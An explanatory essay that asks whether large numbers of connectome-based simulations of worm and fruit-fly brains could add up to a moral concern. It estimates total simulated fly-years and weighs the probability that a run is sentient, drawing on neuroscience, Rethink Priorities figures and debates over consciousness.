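# Do vast numbers of simulated worm and fly brains add up to a moral concern?

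## What is the argument, and what is being simulated?

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, and *Drosophila melanogaster*, the common fruit fly, are both standard laboratory animals. Neuroscientists have mapped the nervous system of each, including which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses (the junctions through which one neuron acts on another). Such a map is called a connectome. A programmer can turn it into a simulation by giving every neuron simple rules of activity, activating some of them, and computing what the rest do over time. Each execution of the program is called a run, and anyone who has the files can start another.

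Few people who know these programs think that a run feels anything. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a lay guide to the fly models, states flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. But being fairly sure is different from being certain, and a small chance multiplied by a very large number of runs may not stay small. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Any given run has some probability, above zero, of being sentient.
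2. If it is sentient, it has some welfare: things go well or badly for it.
3. Welfare adds up across runs, so that two runs in the same state contain twice the welfare of one.
4. Runs are cheap, and people can multiply them without any clear limit.
5. So the total expected welfare of all the runs can become large.

In this argument, sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. Many writers use the word more loosely. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, uses it to mean the capacity to feel and experience, whatever the experience is like. The narrower sense fits premise 2 better, because a being that experienced colours and sounds but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would have no welfare to add up.

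A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient, unlike an expensive microscope, which people handle with care for the sake of its owner. The argument depends on the premise that sentience is enough to make something a moral patient, a common view among people who work to protect animals. In Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter*, officers of PETA and the Humane Society of the United States both said that animals deserve protection because they are sentient, or can suffer.

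Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket that has a one in a hundred chance of paying £500 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of £5. Similarly, the expected welfare of a being that may or may not be sentient is how good or bad its experience would be if it were sentient, multiplied by the probability that it is.

For the simulations this gives a short formula:

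E = p × w × T

Here p is the probability that a given run is sentient, and w is its welfare per unit of simulated time if it is, which is negative if the experience is bad. T is the total simulated time over all runs, measured as time that passes for the modelled animal. If a computer takes an hour to simulate one second of a fly's activity, the run adds one second to T. A faster computer would add more simulated time in the same hour. The formula uses the same p and w for every run. If runs differ, E is the sum over all runs of each run's own probability times welfare times duration.

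An example with invented numbers shows how the formula behaves. Suppose one minute of a person's moderate headache counts as −1, and a simulated fly, if it is sentient, has a welfare of w = −0.001 per simulated minute. If p is one in 100,000, a one-minute run has an expected welfare of −0.00000001, which is negligible. A billion such runs add up to −10, or ten minutes of headache, and a trillion add up to −10,000, or about a week of headache.

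The three factors count equally, so an estimate of p that is a thousand times too high distorts the result as much as counting a thousand times too many runs. In the example, cutting p to one in 100 million brings the week of headache back to ten minutes. T is the only factor that anyone could, in principle, measure from logs. If p or w is exactly zero, the number of runs makes no difference.

### The worm and the fly

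The adult hermaphrodite worm has 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of its wiring for almost 40 years, and now have maps for both adult sexes (Emmons, 2024, *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*), but they still don't know what all of the wiring does. Of the 46 classes of interneuron, which pass signals between other neurons, Emmons lists 26 whose functions remain largely unknown.

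OpenWorm, an open-source project that has worked on a digital worm since about 2011, maintains a tool called c302 that generates models of the worm's nervous system from such data. Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026), in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, put a c302 model with all 302 neurons on a single experimental Intel chip. Their models ran between 514 and 1,211 times faster on the chip than on the conventional software they used for comparison. Premise 4 therefore probably holds for the worm.

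The fly's brain is much larger than the worm's. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in the brain of one female fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announces a map of a male with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The male map is larger partly because it includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. Even a network this large needs only modest hardware. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a way to fit a fly network of 166,700 neurons on one reprogrammable chip.

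Most people who run a fly brain start from the model that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built from the female map. Its neurons are of a type called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each one keeps two numbers, a voltage v and a quantity g that stands for the input it has lately received, and they change by two rules:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T_m

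dg/dt = −g / τ

The first rule pulls the voltage towards its resting level, V_rest, plus any input. The constant pull back to rest is the "leak". The second rule makes the input fade. The team set the resting level to −52 millivolts, T_m to 20 milliseconds and τ to 5 milliseconds. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, drops back to rest and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, it changes g in each downstream neuron by 0.275 millivolts per synapse between them, upwards if its chemical messenger is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. With these settings, a resting neuron needs simultaneous input from roughly 160 excitatory synapses to reach its threshold, or more sustained input from fewer.

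Every neuron in the brain model follows the same rules with the same constants, and only the wiring differs. Shiu and colleagues had to tune only one number, the strength of a single synapse. Others have adopted this approach. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) applies the same equations and parameters to a different female's brain and nerve cord, and *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) uses 138,639 neurons of the same kind to study vision.

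The model predicts the behavior of real fly neurons better than one might expect. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, fired every time. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in 1 simulation out of 100. They could check 164 predictions against experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct. The figure is 84% without a screening test in which most of the neurons did nothing, as the model had predicted.

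The same experiment also suggests that little happens in a typical run. Neurons in this model never fire without input, and when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, 455 of the model's 127,400 neurons became active, or about a third of one per cent. T includes silent minutes as well as active ones, so a large total of simulated hours could contain little activity.

Shiu and colleagues say the model leaves out the shapes of neurons, the direct electrical junctions between them, neurons that signal without spikes, the animal's internal state, and the neuropeptides that carry slower chemical messages over a distance. Learning and hormones are largely missing too, so the simulated fly is never hungry, and nothing that happens to it changes how it responds later.

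How much these gaps matter is partly an experimental question, and there is some evidence from worms. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time in living worms and recorded the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Predictions computed from the wiring agreed poorly with the measurements, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to their targets outside any synapse, by routes that no wiring map shows.

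*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves "emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail, and "simulation" for one that need only match the brain's outputs. Its minimum for an emulation includes neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting systems of neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits respond). The usual fly model has none of these. A contributor to the magazine Asterisk argued in 2025 that it isn't really a simulation either, because it cannot reproduce the working of a whole fly brain. In ordinary use "simulation" covers all these programs, and the argument does not depend on the label, since Premise 1 requires only a probability above zero. Still, people can run only the crude models by the million, so anyone who thinks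 that biological detail matters to sentience should expect p to be lowest where T is highest.

### Who has raised the worry

The concern about numbers predates any working model of a fly brain. When *Minds that May Matter* appeared, OpenWorm's Stephen Larson guessed that a virtual fly was about two decades away, and he looked forward to studying thousands of virtual animals in place of dozens of real ones. The article concluded that if virtual animals do suffer, those suffering in one computer laboratory could easily outnumber the live animals that researchers could ever experiment on.

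The article's experts disagreed about whether simulated animals could suffer. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a simulated animal to a simulated waterfall, which isn't wet. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that behaviour should count, and that a sufficiently complex model would not differ importantly from the real thing. A reader who is completely confident that Harnad is right would set p at zero, and the argument would fail at premise 1. A reader who only finds Harnad more persuasive than Dennett would give p a small value above zero, and the argument could proceed to the multiplication.

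Even at this early stage, the article also noted that caution had a drawback, because treating simulations as possible sufferers might encourage scientists to keep using live animals, which are far more likely to suffer.

The question came back in March 2026, after Eon Systems showed a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team connected the Shiu model to an existing virtual body. Events in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae or contact with sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons. The brain model computes a response over 15 milliseconds of simulated time, and a handful of its output neurons then steer separate controllers, which the team adapted from software trained to imitate fly movements. The controllers move the body, which changes what it senses, and the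 cycle repeats.

On 9 March, the day before that explanation came out, Braathen (2026) asked whether a fly that exists only in a computer warrants moral consideration. The question appeared in *Trym Braathen's Quick takes*, a post on an effective altruism discussion forum. Braathen also asked whether people could raise the world's total welfare by making millions of such simulations under ideal fruit-fly conditions. This is the same argument with a positive w. Anyone who accepts the formula as a reason not to run unhappy flies must also accept it, other things being equal, as a reason to mass-produce happy ones.

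Braathen wrongly believed that the researchers had fully copied the fly's brain. One person who replied had leaned towards yes, but became much less confident after reading the company's own list of what was missing. That reaction is sensible and lowers p, but it does not by itself defeat the argument, which was designed for small values of p.

A wave of playful fly demonstrations in September 2026 caused more unease, though not always about the number of simulations. Webb thinks the fly connectome is unlikely to be sentient and would not want the experiments to stop. But Webb is troubled by a lack of respect for something derived from a living animal, and by the chance that such software is a precursor to software that will one day feel. Someone could have the same concerns about a single simulation.

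The argument from numbers is open to challenge at several points. The amount of simulation actually run (T) is an empirical question, and it may be much smaller than talk of millions of flies suggests. The probability that one run is sentient may be negligible or zero. If the doubt is whether programs of this kind can feel at all, the answer is the same for every run, so a million runs are no more likely than one to include a sentient one. Even if a run is sentient, its welfare may be minute, and an exact repeat of an earlier run may add nothing to the total. Whether the total counts as large depends on what it is compared with, and the obvious comparisons are farmed insects and the tiny worms in soil, which are alive. Some philosophers deny that small harms to many individuals can add up to outweigh a great harm to one. Someone who accepts all the adding may still refuse to let a minute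 probability decide what to do just because it is multiplied by an enormous number.

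## How many worm and fly simulations are run?

We can measure T, the total simulated time, in fly-years. A fly-year is one year of simulated time for one fly, or about 8,766 hours. One simulation covering a whole year would add up to a fly-year, and so would 31.6 million simulations of one second each. The number of runs alone is a poor measure of T because runs have no standard length. In the worm software of Rosen and colleagues, for example, an experiment is one simulation "of an arbitrary duration".

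Nobody keeps a register of worm and fly simulations, so any figure for how much people have run is largely guesswork. We can say how much they could run, because researchers have measured quite well how much computation a simulated second takes.

### What a second of fly time costs

Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, timed the Shiu model on ordinary and specialised hardware. Their main test stimulates about 20 sugar-sensing neurons for one simulated second. Brian 2, a standard simulator for ordinary computers, took 4.4 seconds to run this test, while twelve of Intel's experimental Loihi 2 chips took 0.054 seconds.

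Most of that advantage comes from how few neurons fire in the sugar test. A Loihi 2 chip passes messages only when neurons fire, so it can simulate a mostly inactive brain quickly. When the team made every neuron fire at random 40 times a second, the chips took 5.8 seconds to simulate each second and Brian 2 took 14. In a year, the twelve chips could simulate more than 18 fly-years of the sugar test, but only about two months of a brain that active.

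A programmer can also make a simulation faster by making it less accurate. The standard model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. With steps of a full millisecond, the chips ran the sugar test in 0.012 seconds, a rate of about 80 fly-years a year. The team had to round the delay between neurons from 1.8 milliseconds to 2 to fit the longer steps.

Cheaper hardware is slower but can still simulate a fly in real time. *FPGAFly* reports that one reprogrammable chip takes an average of 0.87 seconds to simulate one second of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, though it falls slightly behind real time under sustained bright visual input. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist's account of a similar model, gives about 0.7 seconds on an RTX 3070 Ti gaming graphics card and a little over 4 seconds on the computer's main processor.

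| Hardware | Network | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer, Brian 2 (Wang and colleagues) | female brain, about 140,000 neurons | 4.4 to 14 s |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips (Wang and colleagues) | same | 0.054 to 5.8 s |
| One reprogrammable chip (*FPGAFly*) | male brain and nerve cord, 166,700 neurons | 0.87 s on average |
| One gaming graphics card (*Fly Rig Anatomy*) | same | about 0.7 s |

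These times are for simulating one fly at a time. Eon Systems' public code can run up to 32 trials at once on a consumer graphics card. The extra trials need little memory, because every run uses the same wiring and the card stores it only once. The Shiu model's wiring has about 15 million connections, after merging all the synapses between the same two neurons, and takes up over 100 megabytes. Each run also stores two numbers per neuron, which add up to only about one megabyte for the whole brain. The card still has to update every neuron in every copy, so simulating 32 flies takes more computation than simulating one.

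Electricity is a modest expense. The RTX 3070 Ti is rated at 290 watts, so at the speed in the table it uses roughly 200 joules per simulated second. A fly-year therefore takes about 1,700 kilowatt-hours, which costs $170 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

Better hardware could greatly reduce this. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports using 11,362 joules to simulate 15 minutes of a standard model of a small patch of mammalian cortex, or 12.6 joules per simulated second. That is about 13 billionths of a joule each time a spike reaches a target neuron. If the male fly network used the same energy per delivery, and each of its neurons fired 12 times a second, it would use about 4 joules per simulated second, and the electricity for a fly-year would cost less than $4. Nobody has measured this for a fly, and the estimate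 assumes that energy use rises in proportion to the number of spikes delivered.

### What people have run so far

Published fly experiments add up to hours of simulated time. The largest set in a simulated body is probably the one in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. For each of three versions of the network, the team let 20 simulated flies with different random input and starting conditions search for odours in nine arenas, which makes 540 runs. In one arena the normal fly walked about 193 millimetres, and its usual speed was around 9 millimetres a second, so a run probably lasts about twenty seconds and all 540 about three hours. Follow-up experiments added several hundred more runs, which might double or triple the total.

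*FPGAFly* involved far more runs but a similar amount of simulated time. It used the fly network to recognise handwritten digits, a common test for this kind of hardware. It ran 10,000 test images in each of four number formats, and 50,000 more images to train the part that reads out the answer. Each image lasted a tenth of a second, so the roughly 90,000 presentations add up to two and a half hours of simulated time.

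Researchers also run many simulations that they never publish. If a hundred groups had each run ten times the three hours above, the total would be 3,000 hours, or about a third of a fly-year.

Hobbyists have probably overtaken them. The male connectome came out on 3 September 2026. Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed the simulated network moving a fly around in Minecraft, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026). Gizmodo (2026) dates Alex Wormuth's Doom-playing fly to 6 September and Jessica Paquette's Super Mario 64 fly to 7 September. By 26 September, Webb could link to a list of hundreds of demonstrations.

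Each program feeds the game's picture to the fly's sensory neurons and controls the buttons with the activity of output neurons chosen by the programmer. Wormuth added a form of punishment. According to *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026), damage in the game stimulates two dopamine-releasing cells that are meant to change how the network responds in future. In Paquette's video, Mario jumps about and repeatedly walks into walls.

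The speed of development matters more for T than the quality of the play. Paquette had an AI model write the entire program. When someone with no knowledge of neuroscience can build a working simulated fly in a few days, the number of runs depends mostly on how many people want to do it for fun.

Some versions run on the user's hardware rather than the builder's. The programmer snedea's *FlyBrain* simulates 139,255 neurons in real time in a web browser. *A real fly brain · in your browser · no install* sends each new visitor about 300 megabytes of data and then simulates a brain, nerve cord and body on the visitor's graphics hardware. Each visitor to such a page starts another run and pays for the electricity.

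Any rough total requires guesswork. If 500 demonstrations have each run for 100 hours at real-time speed, they add up to 50,000 hours, or nearly six fly-years. A million five-minute visits to browser versions would add between nine and ten more. The real total could easily be ten times higher or lower. Still, tens of fly-years seems more plausible than thousands, and is far less than the phrase "millions of simulated flies" suggests.

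### What counts as a run

Those totals treat every demonstration as a simulated fly brain, and many are less than that.

The clearest exception is *FlyJack*, in which a fly appears to play blackjack. Its makers simulated the brain's response to each situation five times and saved the results. When the fly has to decide whether to take another card, the program picks one of the five recordings, so playing more hands adds nothing to T. The makers state on the page that it simulates nothing live.

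DesktopFly, an animated insect that walks around a Mac's screen, computes neural activity for only 668 mapped neurons, less than 0.5 per cent of the male fly's network. snedea's browser fly keeps all the neurons of the female brain but only 2.7 million connections, compared with about 15 million in the Shiu model. Both are real simulations, and there is no obvious point at which a network with missing parts stops being a simulated fly. But adding an hour of DesktopFly to an hour of the full model combines rather different things.

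Other demonstrations include a full network that contributes little to what the viewer sees. Mineault found that most of those whose code he could inspect lacked a working loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly, for instance, had trained so heavily on a single song that it made little use of what it saw, and it failed on other songs. Eon Systems' fly leaves the walking itself to separate controllers. Here the behaviour is a poor guide, but the time still counts. If the program computes the whole brain for an hour, it has produced an hour of simulated fly brain, whatever moves the legs. (Whether impressive behaviour is evidence of sentience is a separate matter.)

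The Doom fly may hardly register the game. *Fly Rig Anatomy* traces what happens to a picture once it enters the simulated eye. In a living fly, the first cells of the visual system give graded responses, without spikes. The standard model makes every neuron spike or stay silent, and the signal dies out after the first relay. In the paper's tests, the neurons that should carry vision into the central brain fired at the same low rate whatever the image. The Doom and Mario simulations feed in their pictures at the early visual stage, and their makers had to add constant background input to keep the network responsive.

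Another part of the network can get stuck firing. *Fly Rig Anatomy* describes a loop between the areas that handle smell and memory, which switches on after almost any stimulus and never switches off. About 410 cells then fire 400 times a second each, while the average across the whole network is about 12 per cell. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* found something similar in a female's wiring. About 68% of the model's Kenyon cells, the neurons in which a fly stores memories of smells, responded to any odour, and most kept firing after the odour had gone. In a real fly, 5 to 10% respond. So not every run is as quiet as the sugar test, and a simulated fly left running in a game may be very active in a way that no living fly's brain is.

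Only a third of the same paper's 540 runs used the fly's actual wiring. In another third, the team had shuffled which neurons connect to which, and in the rest they had removed the mushroom body, a centre for smell and memory that contains the Kenyon cells. These control runs are normal scientific practice and take as much computation as the others. Whether they count as simulated flies depends on how much the exact wiring matters.

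To estimate T, it seems best to count the simulated seconds during which a program is computing all or nearly all of a connectome, and to count smaller circuits separately. Replays don't count. A batch of 32 counts as 32 runs, because each copy has its own voltages and history. This rule doesn't settle whether a fly with a shuffled connectome, or one with its smell circuits stuck on, should get the same p as an ordinary one.

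### Worms and evolutionary searches

Simulating a bare worm network takes far less computation than simulating a fly's. The worm has 302 neurons and, by Wang and colleagues' count, roughly 6,700 synapses. The male fly network has about 550 times as many neurons and 3,800 times as many connections. If the gaming card in the table could run a full load of worms as efficiently as it runs one fly, it would produce between 800 and 5,600 worm-years a year.

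Special hardware also reduces energy use. Rosen and colleagues' chip ran simulations faster than their conventional setup while cutting power by almost half, so each simulation should use roughly 900 to 2,300 times less energy. But the chip runs spiking neurons, which the worm mostly doesn't have; Wang and colleagues describe its nervous system as non-spiking.

More faithful worm simulations take much more computation. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues described in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024, includes only 136 neurons, but it divides each into compartments with their own electrical properties and connects the network to a simulated body in fluid. *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives rough estimates of the computation needed at different levels of detail. A very simple neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second. One that reproduces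 the electrical currents across the cell membrane takes about 1.2 million, and dividing it into many compartments can multiply that by another thousand or more. On those figures, 136 detailed neurons could take several hundred thousand times as much computation as 302 simple ones. Worm neurons have simple shapes, so the true ratio is probably lower, but people are still unlikely to run nearly as many detailed worms as they could crude ones.

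The worm's numbers could nevertheless grow large because of the way modellers fill gaps in the data. A connectome does not show how strongly each connection acts or how each neuron responds. The Shiu model gets by with the same values everywhere, but worm modellers have often had to search for values that make the model behave like a worm, and a common method is evolutionary search. It works like this:

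1. The program creates a population of models with the same wiring and different random values for the unknown quantities.
2. It runs each model several times, perhaps from different starting positions, and scores the behaviour. A model of salt-seeking might score higher the closer it gets to the salt.
3. It keeps the models with the best scores and discards the others.
4. It fills the empty places with altered copies of the survivors, changing some values at random and sometimes mixing values from two parents.
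5. It returns to step 2 and repeats the process for hundreds or thousands of generations.

In *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, Izquierdo and Beer (2013) used a search of this kind to study how worms steer towards salt. They ran the search many times because different sets of values can produce equally good steering, and they wanted to compare the solutions. Their model covered a small circuit from salt-sensing neurons to the neck muscles, so by the rule above its runs belong in the column for partial networks.

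The simulated time in one search is easy to calculate:

T = population × generations × trials per model × simulated seconds per trial

To illustrate with invented round numbers, a search might test 100 models per generation for 1,000 generations, with 10 trials per model and 50 simulated seconds per trial. That makes a million runs and 50 million simulated seconds, or about 1.6 worm-years. Repeating the search from 100 different random starts would raise the totals to 100 million runs and about 160 worm-years. One person with an ordinary research budget could do this with a bare 302-neuron network. On the earlier estimate for a graphics card, a single search would take between two and seventeen hours.

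This is the most realistic way for the number of runs to reach the millions, and the runs are unlike those in the September demonstrations. Nobody watches them. Nearly all the models are failures that the program discards within moments, and many differ from their parents only slightly. (Whether a million such variants amount to a million separate chances of sentience is a question for later.)

The same search on a whole fly would take the gaming card a little over a year, which helps to explain why fly modellers tend to reuse the Shiu model's settings. *FlyJack* avoids long computation in another way. Its wiring never changes, so its makers could record the brain's responses once and then train only the small component that reads them. But some September projects, as Mineault notes, adjusted a network by training through the connectome itself, which usually means simulating the connectome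 again at each step. If people start wanting simulated flies that learn or play well, the demand for simulated time could rise steeply.

At the far end of the scale, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to produce intelligence by re-running the evolution of nervous systems on a computer. They assumed about 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time, most of them in insects and other small animals, over a billion years, which makes 10³⁴ neuron-years. To simulate all of this in one year, using the simplest neuron model at 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, a computer would need to perform about 10³⁷ operations per second. Allowing for uncertainty about the level of detail, they put the range at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴.

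A million AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would together perform 10²¹, which is ten billion times too few even for the bottom of that range. No existing computer can therefore come close to simulating evolution at its real scale. For fly brains, 10³⁴ neuron-years is about 7 × 10²⁸ fly-years. The searches that people actually run are tiny by comparison.

### What a cluster could run

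If 1,000 RTX 3070 Ti cards each simulated the male fly's brain and nerve cord at 1.46 times real time, the speed in *Fly Rig Anatomy*, they would produce 1,460 fly-years in a year of continuous running. The cards would use about 2.5 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $250,000 at ten cents each, not counting cooling and the rest of the computers. A university or a small company could afford this.

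The main uncertainty is how fast each card can run the simulation. Running flies in batches and using newer hardware should both raise the speed, perhaps tenfold together, which would give around 15,000 fly-years. A more active network or more detailed neurons would lower it, possibly by a great deal. The estimate also leaves out the computing time needed to simulate the body, including muscles, joints and contact with the ground. For a small network, this may be most of the total.

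The cluster's 1,460 fly-years, a year's work by a thousand graphics cards, contain about 770 million simulated minutes. Under the invented welfare numbers from the previous section, that equals a little under eight minutes of one person's headache. The tens of fly-years that people may have run so far equal a few seconds of it.

A trillion one-minute runs, the example that amounted to a week of headache, would add up to about 1.9 million fly-years. At the documented speed, that would require 1.3 million cards running for a year. The largest technology companies own enough hardware to do it, but the projects described here would each need at most a tiny fraction of that fly time.

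A billion one-minute runs is a less remote prospect. An evolutionary search on the whole fly, with 10,000 models in each of 10,000 generations and 10 one-minute trials per model, would take that many runs, or about 1,900 years of simulated fly time. The thousand-card cluster could finish it in about 16 months.

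## How likely is it that one run is sentient?

Fly-years matter morally only if p, the probability that a given run is sentient, is above zero. Nobody can measure p, but it is possible to split it into parts that people know a little more about. For a run to be sentient, three statements would normally have to be true:

- A: the living animal is sentient.
- C: a program on a computer can be sentient, if it reproduces the right features of a sentient animal.
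- M: this model reproduces those features.

The probability that all of them hold is a chain of conditional probabilities:

p = P(A) × P(C given A) × P(M given A and C)

The formula ignores the chance that a run feels something although the living animal feels nothing, which would be odd in a stripped-down copy.

The words "given A" matter because a reason to believe A can also be a reason to doubt C. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post on the philosopher Ned Block, mentions his suggestion that theories based on computation tend to favour consciousness in AI over consciousness in simple animals such as insects, while theories based on finer physical detail may do the reverse.

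Suppose someone is undecided between a biological theory and a computational one, at 50% each. If the biological theory is right, a fly has an 80% chance of being sentient and a computer has none. If the computational theory is right, the fly's chance is 10% and the computer's is 90%. Averaged over both theories, the fly and the computer each have a 45% chance, and multiplying these gives about 20%. But both can be sentient only if the computational theory is right, so the chance that both are is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5%. Multiplying one expert's figure for flies by another's for computers may lead to the same mistake.

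### The living animal

The philosopher Jonathan Birch sorts animals into categories without giving them probabilities of sentience. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in making policy (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2025, *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*). The evidence must also be rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. Birch counts all adult insects, including fruit flies, as candidates. He places nematodes, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*, in a lower category, "investigation priorities". Some animals in this category might be just as sentient as the candidates but less well studied.

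Birch includes adult insects because they all have a central complex, a region in the middle of the brain, and describes this as a judgement call. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that, on more popular views, sentience depends on how neural elements connect, whichever region they are in. The objection is relevant to simulations because connections are the only thing a connectome-based model copies in detail.

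The usual source for numbers is Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose work includes animal welfare. Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, gives fruit flies an average probability of being sentient of 45%, with a range from 7% to 92%. For *C. elegans*, the average is 6.8%, with a range from zero (after rounding) to 27%.

These figures are mostly the opinions of three researchers. Duffy adjusted their estimates by comparing the number of signs of sentience each animal shows with the number that also occur in unconscious human processes. This raised the fly's probability from 42.5% to 45.1% and lowered the worm's from 7.8% to 6.8%. The adjustment depends on an exponent of ¼, which Duffy calls "somewhat arbitrary" and says could just as justifiably be ½ or ⅙.

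One of the three, Daniela Waldhorn, had declined to give numbers. In the 2019 post where Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues set out their views, Waldhorn wrote that knowledge of invertebrates was not mature enough for informative numerical estimates, and instead rated fruit flies "probably yes" and *C. elegans* "probably no". Duffy then converted these ratings into numbers, reading "probably no" as 10 to 35%. The midpoint of that range is 22.5%, and Waldhorn's view makes up a third of the average, so it contributes 7.5 percentage points of the worm's 7.8% starting figure. The other two researchers had put the worm below 1 or 2%, and the median in Duffy's results is 0.4%. Duffy has since described the conversion as off-the-cuff and said that a figure lower than 6.8% would be more appropriate.

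So the published numbers for A are soft, particularly for the worm. They are still better than anything available for C and M.

### Computers and living cells

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Eon Systems, the company behind the March 2026 fly, takes this view. According to Gizmodo, it believes that a digital copy of a human brain would be conscious if it perfectly reproduced every neuron's firing.

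The main argument for functionalism is a thought experiment that the philosopher David Chalmers developed in the 1990s. A surgeon replaces your neurons one at a time with chips, each of which responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did. You would behave as before and still say that you could see and feel. If the chips could not support experience, yours would either vanish at a single replacement or fade while you sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers found both implausible. But the argument covers only replacements that affect neighbouring neurons in every way the originals did. The neurons in the Shiu model, the usual fly model, do far less, so one can accept Chalmers's conclusion and still think that a run of the model feels nothing.

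Others doubt that computer chips could ever produce consciousness. Godfrey-Smith, in *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, ties consciousness to electrical oscillations across cell membranes in living brains, and thinks artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce them. A fly simulation calculates a voltage for every neuron, but it stores that voltage as a number in memory and has no membranes. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* makes a case for tying consciousness to our nature as living organisms, and concludes that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or more life-like. A connectome-based simulation is fairly brain-like but not very life-like, since it has no metabolism and nothing to keep alive.

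*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* distinguishes two objections to computer consciousness. One is doubt about whether computers can achieve the broad abilities of conscious animals. The other is the belief that, even if they did, they would lack some necessary low-level process. If simulated flies come to see, learn and choose as real ones do, someone who holds only the first objection should raise C. Someone who holds the second has no reason to, however good the simulation gets.

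Rejecting functionalism doesn't settle C either. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that a person could deny that computation is enough for consciousness and still think digital systems can be conscious if their hardware meets certain architectural conditions. Someone else could accept that computation is enough but think it must be at least partly analogue, which would rule out ordinary computers. On some of these views, the same fly model might be capable of experience on an experimental brain-like chip but not on a graphics card.

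Expert opinion varies widely. *AI and Consciousness* describes a substantial probability of conscious AI in the near term as a mainstream view among leading experts, but lists others, including Block and Godfrey-Smith, who think conscious AI is far off, if possible at all. I don't think either camp should be dismissed lightly, and an informed person could put C at 50% or at 1%.

### A worm that walks like a fly

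A simulated fly's walking and grooming don't prove that the model has captured something important, though people who see them naturally suspect it has. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) presents a counterexample, in which a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons was connected to a simulated fly's body. Readings from 148 sensors in the body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. A separate artificial network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.

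The team left the worm network unchanged and trained only the converter, using deep reinforcement learning. Movements score higher the more closely they match recordings of real walking flies, and the training program adjusts the converter to raise the score. The result walks very much like a fly. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has in total, so the worm's wiring cannot encode how to walk on six legs.

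Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's, because all the learning happens in the converter. They did not test this, and a reviewer for the journal eLife asked them to. Another reviewer noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the network might supply a real biological rhythm that the converter uses. A third suspected that it would be harder to get the same result with behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight.

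These are fair criticisms of the stronger claim that the worm's wiring was irrelevant, but lifelike walking is still poor evidence of a lifelike brain. If a model that has lost everything important about the fly is about as likely to walk well as one that has kept it, seeing a model walk well should not change M. The same applies to Eon's fly. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network attached to its body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who built the standard brain model and now heads engineering at Eon, accepted that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy".

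Poor performance isn't strong evidence against sentience either. Weir's *What It's Like To Be A Worm* describes Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors diagnosed a persistent vegetative state after an illness. When she could communicate again, she reported having been aware and frightened for much of the time. Bainbridge had a human brain, and there was every reason to think it could support experience. But her case shows why a simulated fly's clumsiness at Super Mario is little evidence about whether it feels.

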